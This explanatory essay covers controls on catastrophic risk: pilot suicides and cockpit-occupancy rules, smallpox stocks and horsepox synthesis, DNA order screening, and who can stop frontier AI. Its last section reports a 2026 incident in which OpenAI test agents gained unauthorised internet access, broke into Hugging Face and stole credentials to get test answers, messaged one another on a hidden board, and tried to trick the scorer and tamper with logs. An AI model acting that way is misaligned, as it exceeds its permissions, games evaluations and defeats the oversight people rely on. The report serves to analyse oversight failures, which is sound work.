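Normally one pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments and handles the radio, and each has a full set of controls. Under the "1% rule" in pilot medical standards, regulators accept roughly a 1% annual chance that a pilot will become incapacitated, because the other pilot can take over. BEA pointed out that this reasoning fails if the second pilot is out of the room, or if the first is trying to crash the plane. It suggested that the acceptable chance of missing a mental disorder that could lead to a deliberate crash should be a hundred times lower, at 0.01%, but admitted that this might be hard to achieve.

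The investigators also searched their own records and those of the UN's aviation agency for similar events since 1980. They found six crashes with passengers aboard, including flight 9525, that were or may have been deliberate.

| Flight | Deaths | Where the other pilot was | What BEA reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines, 1982 | 24 | In the cockpit | The captain, who had schizophrenia, forced the nose down just before landing |
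| Royal Air Maroc, 1994 | 44 | In the cockpit | The captain deliberately flew into the ground |
| SilkAir, 1997 | 104 | Not stated | Both recorders stopped before the dive, and investigators found no technical cause |
| EgyptAir, 1999 | 217 | Outside, then back at the controls | The relief co-pilot pushed the nose down, for unknown reasons |
| LAM Mozambique, 2013 | 33 | Outside the door | Someone set the autopilot to descend to the ground while the captain was alone |
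| Germanwings, 2015 | 150 | Outside the door | The co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to the ground |

In at least three of these cases, another pilot was present or got back in time to fight for the controls, but still failed. On the Japan Airlines flight, a co-pilot and a flight engineer were in the cockpit with the captain but could not completely overcome him, according to *On doctors’ accountability and flight deck safety*. He acted 164 feet above the water, which left them only seconds. The EgyptAir captain came back at a much greater height and asked his colleague to pull up with him. The aircraft climbed for a while, then went down again.

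So a second pilot is an imperfect check even when present. His presence may still deter some attempts, but these are missing from the table because a pilot who decides against crashing leaves no record. The Germanwings co-pilot waited until he was alone, which is some evidence that company mattered to him. A second pilot in the cockpit could also have easily reversed the slow descent on autopilot, unless the co-pilot had fought to prevent it.

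### What the doctors knew

The co-pilot had suffered a severe depression in 2008 and 2009, early in his training, and his psychiatrist reported a full recovery. Doctors at the medical centre of Lufthansa, Germanwings's parent company, knew this. They examined him every year and issued certificates that would become invalid if he relapsed. Neither the doctors nor the pilots who flew with him in his last months noticed anything worrying.

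In December 2014 the co-pilot began seeing doctors about poor sleep and trouble with his vision, for which eye specialists could find no physical cause. In February a physician referred him for treatment of an anxiety disorder, and on 10 March the same physician suspected psychosis and recommended a psychiatric hospital. Two days later the physician signed him off work for 19 days, including the day of the crash. He did not send the sick note to Germanwings, and he had held back at least two others. BEA's medical experts could not agree on a firm diagnosis, partly because his relatives and private doctors used their right to refuse interviews. Most thought the records fitted a depressive episode with psychotic symptoms.

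In principle, many people could have stopped the co-pilot from flying. He was supposed to report his own illness, and any of his doctors could have alerted the authorities. But his illness may have impaired the judgment he needed to report it. Losing his licence would also have hurt him financially. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and his employer's insurance would have paid him a single sum of about €59,000 if the loss was permanent. He had written that his medical history made it hard to buy more cover.

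The doctors also had reasons to keep quiet. A German doctor who broke a patient's confidence could go to prison for up to a year. The law made an exception for averting imminent danger but did not define the term. The doctors had told the co-pilot not to work and probably assumed he would obey. BEA concluded that neither the airline nor the authorities could have stopped him from flying that day, because nobody had informed them.

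Canada, Israel and Norway require doctors to report such cases. This adds a way to stop an ill pilot, but it may also discourage some pilots from seeing a doctor, which is the usual argument for confidentiality. Another approach is to let pilots disclose an illness without necessarily losing their careers. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States let some pilots fly while taking certain antidepressants under medical supervision. About one person in ten reports having had a period of depression, and very few of them are a danger to anyone else, so a rule that ends careers at the first diagnosis would mostly lead pilots to hide it.

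### Deliberate crashes and hijackings

The six crashes killed 572 people over 35 years, during which airlines made hundreds of millions of flights. The count could be too high, because Egypt's authorities blamed a mechanical fault for the EgyptAir crash and the SilkAir evidence is circumstantial. It could also be too low, because it omits Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which vanished in 2014 with 239 people aboard and whose cause is unknown. The list also stops in early 2015.

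Figures for aviation as a whole do not help much. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a review of research on depression and suicide among airline pilots, reports that 24 of 7,244 fatal aircraft accidents in the United States between 1993 and 2012 were pilot suicides, or 0.33%, but this count is not limited to airlines. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* looked for a rise after the crash and found three suicides among 454 fatal American accidents in the next two years, compared with six among 1,292 in the previous five. At the earlier rate one would expect about two, so the difference could easily be chance. The nine suicides in the two periods killed only one passenger in total.

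The hijackers of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Among the later crashes on BEA's list, the two in which one pilot was shut out of the cockpit, on the LAM and Germanwings flights, killed 183. Even if all 183 people would have lived without the locked doors, the doors needed to lower the chance of one more attack on the scale of 2001 by only just over six percentage points to prevent more deaths than they caused.

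That seems likely, though nobody can measure it. Airports now search passengers more thoroughly, and passengers who remember 2001 would probably fight a hijacker, so the doors alone do not account for the attacks that have not happened. The comparison also does not show that the doors had to work exactly as they did, because an airline can keep the door and change who is in the cockpit.

### The two-person cockpit rule

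Three days after the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told airlines to reassess the risk of leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit, and recommended keeping at least two authorised people there at all times, or an equivalent safeguard (EASA, 2015). AIN's *EASA Changes Position on Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2015) reported that only one of the two had to be a qualified pilot, so a flight attendant could fill in when the other pilot left. The LAM crash sixteen months earlier had not led to demands for such a rule.

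A flight attendant cannot be expected to land an A320. The two-person rule helps mainly because the attendant can open the cockpit door from the inside, so the absent pilot can return and take over. On flight 9525, the co-pilot would have had to overpower the attendant or block the way to the door for several minutes. He might have managed this, but it would have been much harder than moving a switch to lock the captain out.

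Pilots' organisations disliked the rule. *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), a European Cockpit Association position paper, said the authorities had responded to an extremely rare event without thoroughly assessing the threat. German pilot and flight attendant unions suggested dropping the rule, even though the task force they sat on concluded that it made flying safer. OPSGROUP (2016), which publishes advice for flight operators, raised the smaller problem that many cockpits have only an awkward folding seat for the visitor.

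The most serious objection, like Sagan's warning about extra guards, is that one of the additional people the rule lets into the cockpit might be dangerous. Germanwings had about 780 pilots and 972 cabin crew, so the rule would have more than doubled the number of employees who might be alone with a single pilot. But cabin crew already went into cockpits. A flight attendant had spent three and a half minutes talking with both pilots of flight 9525 during the climb. An EASA task force also found that airlines in many countries had long followed the practice without reporting any incident caused by it. Such incidents would be rare anyway, so the lack of reports is only moderate evidence that the practice is safe, but there was no evidence to the contrary.

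The task force advised keeping the recommendation and reviewing it after a year. EASA surveyed airlines and others, then replaced its advice on 21 July 2016 with a bulletin that let each airline assess its own risks and decide. Australia's regulator took the same approach, which it considered the most practical, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

In *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued on 18 May, EASA again recommends having two authorised people in the cockpit throughout a flight. The agency says that airlines and authorities with experience of such policies have not found that they create greater risks than a pilot being locked out. It also cites research suggesting that reinforced doors can themselves be a hazard when a pilot becomes incapacitated. Besides the LAM and Germanwings crashes, it lists incidents at Transavia in 2012 and Lufthansa in 2024.

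The new bulletin is mainly about illness. The second person's listed duties are to operate the door, to keep anyone from distracting the pilot or touching the controls, and to raise the alarm in an emergency. They do not include restraining a pilot. The emphasis on illness is reasonable, because having a second person at the door helps whether a pilot faints or means harm, and the need is equally urgent in both cases.

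The European recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit is still not binding. The law requires only one suitably qualified pilot to stay at the controls. The other may leave only for operational duties or physiological needs, and never during take-off or landing. An airline can opt out of the recommendation if it gives its national authority a documented assessment showing that its own measures are equally safe. The recommendation also exempts aircraft without a spare cockpit seat and flights with fewer than two cabin crew. The two-person policy is mandatory in the United States, China and Japan, according to EASA.

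The rule takes a few minutes of a flight attendant's time and doesn't weaken the door against an intruder. Little evidence of harm has appeared in countries with the rule, so the 2026 position looks better supported than the one it replaced.

### Air India flight 171

Two pilots were at the controls of Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed just after leaving Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. In a preliminary report published a month later, and quoted in TRT World's *Investigation reveals Air India jet's engines lost fuel just before crashing*, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found that the two engines' fuel switches had moved from RUN to CUTOFF one second apart. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The bureau did not say in the report which pilot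 had asked the question or why the switches had moved.

Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026) reports that the switches moved about three seconds after lift-off. Whatever moved them, someone noticed and returned both to RUN within about 10 to 14 seconds. The engines began to restart, but the aircraft was only 625 feet up and had too little time to recover. A second person is much less help in the first seconds of a flight than at 38,000 feet.

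The investigators have examined both the equipment and the crew. A 2018 American bulletin had warned that the locking feature on some Boeing fuel switches could be disengaged, and Air India had not done the suggested inspections because they were optional. In July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the locking mechanism, according to IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026). The investigators were still examining the thrust control module at the manufacturer's premises in Seattle.

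NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the government told the court on 18 November that the inquiry was almost finished. The court was hearing a request from the captain's father for a separate, independent investigation. Twelve days later, according to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*, the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the bureau to examine a serious electrical failure on the same aircraft in January 2022, but said it was not claiming that the failure had caused the crash. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reported that the authorities had set no date for the final report, so there is still no official finding on the cause.

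## Smallpox virus in two laboratories, and the synthesis of horsepox

Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are authorised to keep smallpox virus. They are separate controls because a release from either could start an epidemic, and neither can check the other the way two pilots sharing an aircraft can. Since the 1970s, the main way of reducing the risk has been to reduce the number of places that hold the virus.

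Smallpox killed about 30% of the people it infected, and about a billion in all, according to Nautilus' *The Case for More Pox Research*. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Countries then stopped routine vaccination, so most people alive today have no protection against smallpox.

### From about 75 laboratories to two

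In the mid-1970s, about 75 laboratories held smallpox virus. WHO asked them to destroy their samples or send them to a few centres with better containment, but it could not force them to comply.

Then the virus escaped in Birmingham, England. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the university's medical school, caught the disease. She died in September, the last person known to have died of smallpox. Her father died in quarantine, apparently of a heart attack, and Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, killed himself. WHO had already rejected the laboratory's application to become a WHO centre, and the laboratory was due to end its smallpox work that year.

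An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct. Expert witnesses disputed this at the university's trial for breaking safety law, and the court acquitted the university. In 1966, another photographer at the same medical school had been the first case in an outbreak of a milder form of smallpox.

The accident made it much harder for laboratories to justify keeping their samples. In 1981 only four countries still had laboratories that worked with the virus or served as WHO centres for it: the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and South Africa. By 1984 Britain and South Africa had destroyed their stocks or handed them over. The remaining stocks were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow. The Moscow samples later went to Vector, a former Soviet weapons laboratory in Koltsovo, Siberia.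 The official date of the move is 1998, but some reports put it several years earlier.

Nobody in Birmingham decided to release the virus, so a rule requiring several people's consent would not have prevented it. Having fewer laboratories reduces the risk of such accidents. If each laboratory had a 0.1% chance of a release in any year (an illustrative figure), 75 laboratories would have a 97% chance of at least one release over 46 years, and two would have a 9% chance.

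WHO inspects both sites every two years, and a committee of experts reviews proposals for research on the live virus. But the American and Russian governments control the buildings, guards and freezers, so WHO could not physically prevent an experiment it had refused to approve.

### Stocks that nobody had declared

Koblentz (2017), in *Are we on the brink of another smallpox outbreak?*, wrote that all known stocks were at the two sites, but unknown stocks may exist elsewhere. In July 2014 a scientist clearing out a cold-storage room at the US National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found six vials from the 1950s labelled as smallpox virus. The CDC found live virus in two of them and destroyed all six in February 2015, with WHO observers present.

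So for about thirty years there had been at least three stocks, and one was not properly guarded because nobody knew it was there. A forgotten vial is less dangerous than one in use, since nobody can plan to misuse a vial they don't know they have. But it can still infect whoever opens it, and there may be other forgotten vials.

Deliberate concealment would be worse. The Soviet Union, which had proposed the eradication campaign and supplied much of its vaccine, also developed smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the programme had produced the virus by the ton. In 1971 an outbreak at Aralsk, a port in Kazakhstan, killed three people, and the Soviet authorities kept it secret. Some specialists trace the outbreak to a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea.

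In 2002 American officials told reporters that several other countries, including Iraq and North Korea, probably had hidden stocks. American searchers found none in Iraq after the invasion of 2003, which is a reason to treat the other suspicions with caution. But they are very hard to refute, because inspectors would have to search every freezer in a country to show that it has no smallpox.

### Whether to destroy the last stocks

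The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, set June 1999 as the date for destroying the remaining virus, but it has put off the decision ever since.

The main argument for destroying the remaining virus is that it could escape by accident or be stolen. Vector had a gas explosion and fire during repairs in September 2019, although the Russian authorities said that part of the building held no dangerous material. Supporters of destruction also point out that scientists already know the virus's genetic sequence, and that smallpox vaccines contain a related virus, vaccinia, rather than smallpox itself. Destruction would also make the rule simpler, because nobody caught with the virus could claim to be allowed to have it.

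Those who want to keep the virus reply that researchers need it to find out whether new drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests work against smallpox. Research on the stocks contributed to tecovirimat, an antiviral drug that American regulators approved in 2018. They also argue that destroying the declared stocks would give an advantage to any country with a hidden one, and that the disease might return from a natural source.

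The case for keeping the smallpox virus was stronger before there were drugs against it. Each research success leaves less work that needs the virus, and keeping two stocks for decades adds up to a real risk of an accident. But eliminating both stocks requires both governments to agree, so either can block it. Neither has much reason to destroy its samples while the other keeps its own.

In 2015 a group of scientists advising WHO concluded that, because of advances in making DNA, nobody could rule out the return of smallpox even if every stock were destroyed. Until recently, both sides could assume that destruction would be final.

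### Horsepox

The following year David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, told a WHO committee that his team had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that no longer circulates in nature and is harmless to humans. *PLOS One* published the work on 19 January 2018. According to Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), nobody had previously synthesised any of the orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

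The project reportedly took about half a year. Koblentz notes that it reportedly cost $100,000 and that the team ordered the genetic material by mail. He quotes Gerd Sutter, a German virologist: "If it's possible with horsepox, it's possible with smallpox."

Such work takes expertise as well as $100,000. Evans's group had years of experience with these viruses. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluded that the work was technically difficult and would remain so after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of people. Still, the holders now included, besides the governments with samples in a freezer, every group with the skill to make the virus and a supplier willing to sell it the DNA, and nobody knows how many such groups there are.

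Several bodies reviewed the horsepox work, and none stopped it. Evans told the Canadian regulators about it before he began. According to WHO's account of his presentation, the regulators might not have fully appreciated the work's significance. This is plausible because safety reviewers usually ask whether an organism could harm staff or escape, and horsepox was harmless. The danger lay in what others might learn from the work. *PLOS One*'s committee for *dual-use research*, meaning research that could be used for good or harm, agreed unanimously that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. Two other journals had reportedly rejected the paper, though not necessarily because of its risks.

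According to Pandora Report (2024), the team gave three reasons for the research: to show that it could be done, to develop a virus that attacks cancer cells, and to produce a possible smallpox vaccine. The vaccine interested Seth Lederman, whose American company Tonix paid for the work. He told Michigan Public (2018) that historical writings pointed to horsepox as the origin of Edward Jenner's 18th-century vaccine. If so, a vaccine based on horsepox might cause fewer side effects than later ones.

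In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case even weaker. The United States had already stockpiled a safer vaccine, so a new one would have needed a clear advantage to sell.

It is harder to dismiss Evans's reason for demonstrating the synthesis, which was that people would not plan for it until they accepted that it could be done. Scientists had made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, but some specialists doubted that anyone could do the same with a poxvirus, which is far larger. An official who believes that the only danger comes from the virus stored in two laboratories will not spend money on checking DNA orders.

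But publishing the methods informed everyone else as well as officials, and it revealed more than a warning to governments would have. Evans could have given officials the evidence privately, and he had already briefed WHO more than a year before publication.

The work also made later projects seem more ordinary. In January 2020, Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia too, and almost nobody reacted, according to *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020).

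### Was it the unilateralist's curse?

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether the project was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 pursues work that the other 99 would have left alone. If each of 100 scientists has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

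The horsepox synthesis fits much of this description. One team was enough to do it, nobody could take the knowledge back, and many specialists thought the work unwise. The journals may have faced the same problem, since a paper rejected by one journal can be sent to another.

The curse is the explanation, however, only if other groups considered the project and held back because they thought it harmful. They may instead have lacked the money or the interest, in which case their inaction gave Evans no reason to think the project harmful. A company hoping to sell a vaccine is also not quite as disinterested as the agents in the model, because it gains if the product succeeds while the rest of the world bears most of the risk. Letting any one group act is just as dangerous when the motive is profit, but asking people to allow for their own errors of judgment would then do less good.

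It is also unclear whether the project did more harm than good. Nobody is known to have synthesised smallpox since, but this is weak evidence of safety, because synthesis would be rare even if the publication had made it several times more likely.

### Experiments on unilateral action

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of horsepox, then tests how people behave when one person can decide for everyone. (The first author is Joshua Lewis of New York University, not Gregory Lewis.) The eight experiments had 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies had 847 more. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to written scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. In every case, the people who could act shared a goal but had different information.

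The researchers found that people often went ahead when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, without allowing for what others might know. People also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from acting even when acting seemed a good idea. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. The second reduced this problem when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

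In *Unilateralist*, Baldava built a computer simulation of one of the games, in which one of two boxes, A and B, holds a prize. The group must open B if any member insists on it, and otherwise opens A. Each member privately gets a clue pointing to one of the boxes, along with the chance that the clue is right, from 51% to 100%. Each member decides beforehand how reliable a clue must be before acting on it.

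In Baldava's approximation, the best shared threshold rises from about 75% for a group of three to 90% for ten and 95% for thirty. His simulated players, fitted to the experimental data, set their thresholds at about 76% on average for a one-cent prize and raise them by less than one percentage point as the group grows from three to thirty. Their thresholds are about four points higher for a one-dollar prize.

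For those settings, the table gives the approximate chance that the group opens box B when the prize is in A.

| Group size | Usual behaviour, one-cent prize | Usual behaviour, one-dollar prize | Best shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 16% | 18% |
| 10 | 54% | 44% | 10% |
| 30 | 89% | 81% | 6% |

These figures come from a simulation, so the real participants' error rates may have differed. The figures agree with the finding that high stakes help a small group. When playing for a dollar, groups of three are already slightly more cautious than they need to be, while groups of thirty still get it wrong four times out of five.

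Baldava reports that the main remedies Lewis and colleagues suggest include limiting how many people can act. In the simulation, cutting a group from thirty to three helps far more than raising the prize a hundredfold. Limiting the number also doesn't depend on anyone reasoning correctly about what the others know. WHO did this for smallpox by closing down stocks, and governments are now trying to do something similar for synthetic viruses by controlling who can buy the DNA.

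The experiments are weaker evidence about real laboratories. Players of the box game could win only a dollar, so they had less motive to continue than a scientist who would lose years of work by stopping. They also decided alone, while a scientist can consult colleagues, regulators and editors.

### Screening DNA orders

A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse the order. The buyer therefore needs the company's agreement, which makes the company a second holder of control.

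For two decades most of this screening was voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to private efforts after the poliovirus synthesis and to software that companies began using in the mid-2000s. Many large suppliers belong to an industry consortium with a common screening procedure. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who heads a DNA company, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can win business from those that screen.

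In April 2024 the US government made screening a condition of its research funding, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months after his deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check customers, screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that the screening software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules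 can lose funding at once and be barred from more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who receive no federal money. Suppliers may screen every customer anyway, because running two systems is inconvenient, but those with only private customers have little reason to. A later administration could change the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding it may not get.

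A private company paid a Canadian laboratory to synthesize horsepox, so a condition attached to American federal grants would probably not have applied. *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* (Epstein, 2023) had already used the project as an example of the danger from privately funded research. Even universal screening might have let the order through, because Evans was a well-known virologist at a respected university, working on a harmless virus with his regulators' knowledge. Screening is designed mainly to stop buyers who have no legitimate use for a sequence, and it is much less suited to judging whether a qualified scientist's project is a good idea.

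That judgment has to come from a review of the research itself. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports on an American policy from July that attempts this. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said the policy treats some kinds of research as too risky to pursue.

Congress could require every American supplier to screen. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would have the commerce secretary require this, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Neither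 bill had become law by mid-November, and both will expire with this Congress in early January, as will the bills on nuclear authority. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

American law would still not cover suppliers in other countries. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends adding screening to the agenda for the two countries' AI talks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She expects that foreign suppliers might adopt American rules without a treaty if selling in the American market required it.

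Until nearly all suppliers screen orders, a buyer refused by one can try another, so the most lenient supplier determines whether the order is filled. Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work in this field, wants, by 2030, more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% screened and nine in ten of those caught a given order, a supplier picked at random would stop it 72% of the time. But a buyer who could try four suppliers independently would have a 73% chance of finding at least one that would fill the order. The new American requirement to report flagged orders to the authorities is therefore as important as refusing them, because a report can prompt an investigation before the buyer finds a more lenient supplier.

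*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes biosecurity specialists who mostly welcomed the November policy as a step forward. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said it would make misuse harder but that some key wording was vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that synthesis is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whatever the source of an outbreak. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI and new laboratory techniques have already made many current screening methods inadequate. Sentinel is paying for better ones, but says it would give screening a lower priority if it proved less robust than hoped.

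## Who can stop a frontier AI system

A DNA company can refuse an order before anyone has made anything dangerous, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as *frontier* systems, may have to stop one that is already running. This is physically easy, because a model can't run without computers and somebody can cut off its access to them. It is harder to notice in time that the system needs to be stopped, and to keep it stopped.

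An engineer on call can end a single test within minutes. Executives can halt any training run or release at their company, and a board can replace the executives. A cloud provider can cut off the computers it rents to the developer. Amazon similarly stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, and Parler stayed offline for about a month. But Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so cutting off these developers would hurt the providers' own investments.

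Governments can block access to a model within their territory. In spring 2023, an order from Italy's privacy regulator led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The order did not stop training elsewhere. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market and can fine a developer that refuses.

None of these people can stop a model once its developer has published its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy.

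### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, began as a charity, and in 2023 a non-profit board still controlled it. Investors had no vote on the board. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered jobs to both men and to any staff who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on 21 November the company announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

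OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and he was out of his job within minutes of its decision. The dismissal failed because the directors needed other people to keep the company running without him. Microsoft's offer to hire him made this much worse, because the board could not stop him from continuing the same work there with the same colleagues and the same supplier of computers. If he had gone, control over that work would have moved to a company the board did not govern.

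It is hard to say why so many employees sided with Altman. Many were loyal to him, and the directors barely explained their decision. A planned share sale, which would have valued the company at about $86 billion, also gave employees a financial reason to want him back.

The episode is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. The directors did not order anyone to stop training a model. A board that could show its staff clear evidence of danger might well keep their support. The same employees could also halt a project by refusing to work on it, although hundreds might have to refuse to have the same force.

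In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, on conditions that included a safety committee on the board of the foundation that controls the company. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release. It is less clear how much this helps with a model that nobody plans to release, like the one that caused most of the trouble in July 2026.

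### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were working as *agents*, which carry out long tasks using software tools with little supervision, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had gained it anyway broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test.

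The technical report that OpenAI published in August makes it possible to follow most of the early decisions.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about odd network activity led back to agents in a cyber test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5–7 July | Agents had taken control of a shared software service, which had then failed | Responders shut it down and repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
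| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |
| 25 July | An internal research model had done most of it | OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model |

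On-call staff considered stopping the tests two weeks before the attack and decided against it. OpenAI identified its part in the attack a week after it ended. Even stopping the tests on 27 June might only have delayed the attack, because the much more serious alarm of 5 July paused them for only a couple of days.

The people on duty on 27 June did not need a committee's permission to end a test, but they did not see what the alert meant. The number of people who had to agree therefore had little to do with the failure. Another team in the company had some of the information the people on duty lacked, having noticed in late May that agents were using the internet without permission. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders still did not grasp in early July the significance of agents leaving messages for one another. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered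 a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several of these signals.

The staff also seem to have needed a reason to stop. It would have been better if they had needed a reason to continue, since a needless halt would only have delayed some test results.

Confirmation came from outside OpenAI. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. California later alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. By OpenAI's account, its own staff were already investigating the alert of 19 July. On either account, Hugging Face provided a second way to detect the attack, because its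 records did not depend on OpenAI's monitoring.

### The outside investigation

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (beSpacific, 2026). They stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

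Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board, and some had spent days trying to trick the program that scored the test, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decision of 27 June and the alarm of 5 July both came before that week. The investigation is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did, but the account of why people let the tests continue comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

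At least one agent refused to join in. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes its reasoning, in which it judged that another agent was acting maliciously. The refusal made little difference because the other agents did not need its consent. Even if each of 1,200 agents independently had a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse would be about six in a million.

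### Pauses and restarts

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused some training for two weeks, including some for its next major model, Astra. On 7 August it announced that it was slowing work on Astra because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration", so the government had no part in the decision.

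Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many Astra jobs had to wait longer, until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. The company restarted its large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

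OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives evidence that it was nevertheless safe to continue. OpenAI ran simulated tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked them 56% of the time, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model might behave differently in a situation OpenAI had not thought to simulate.

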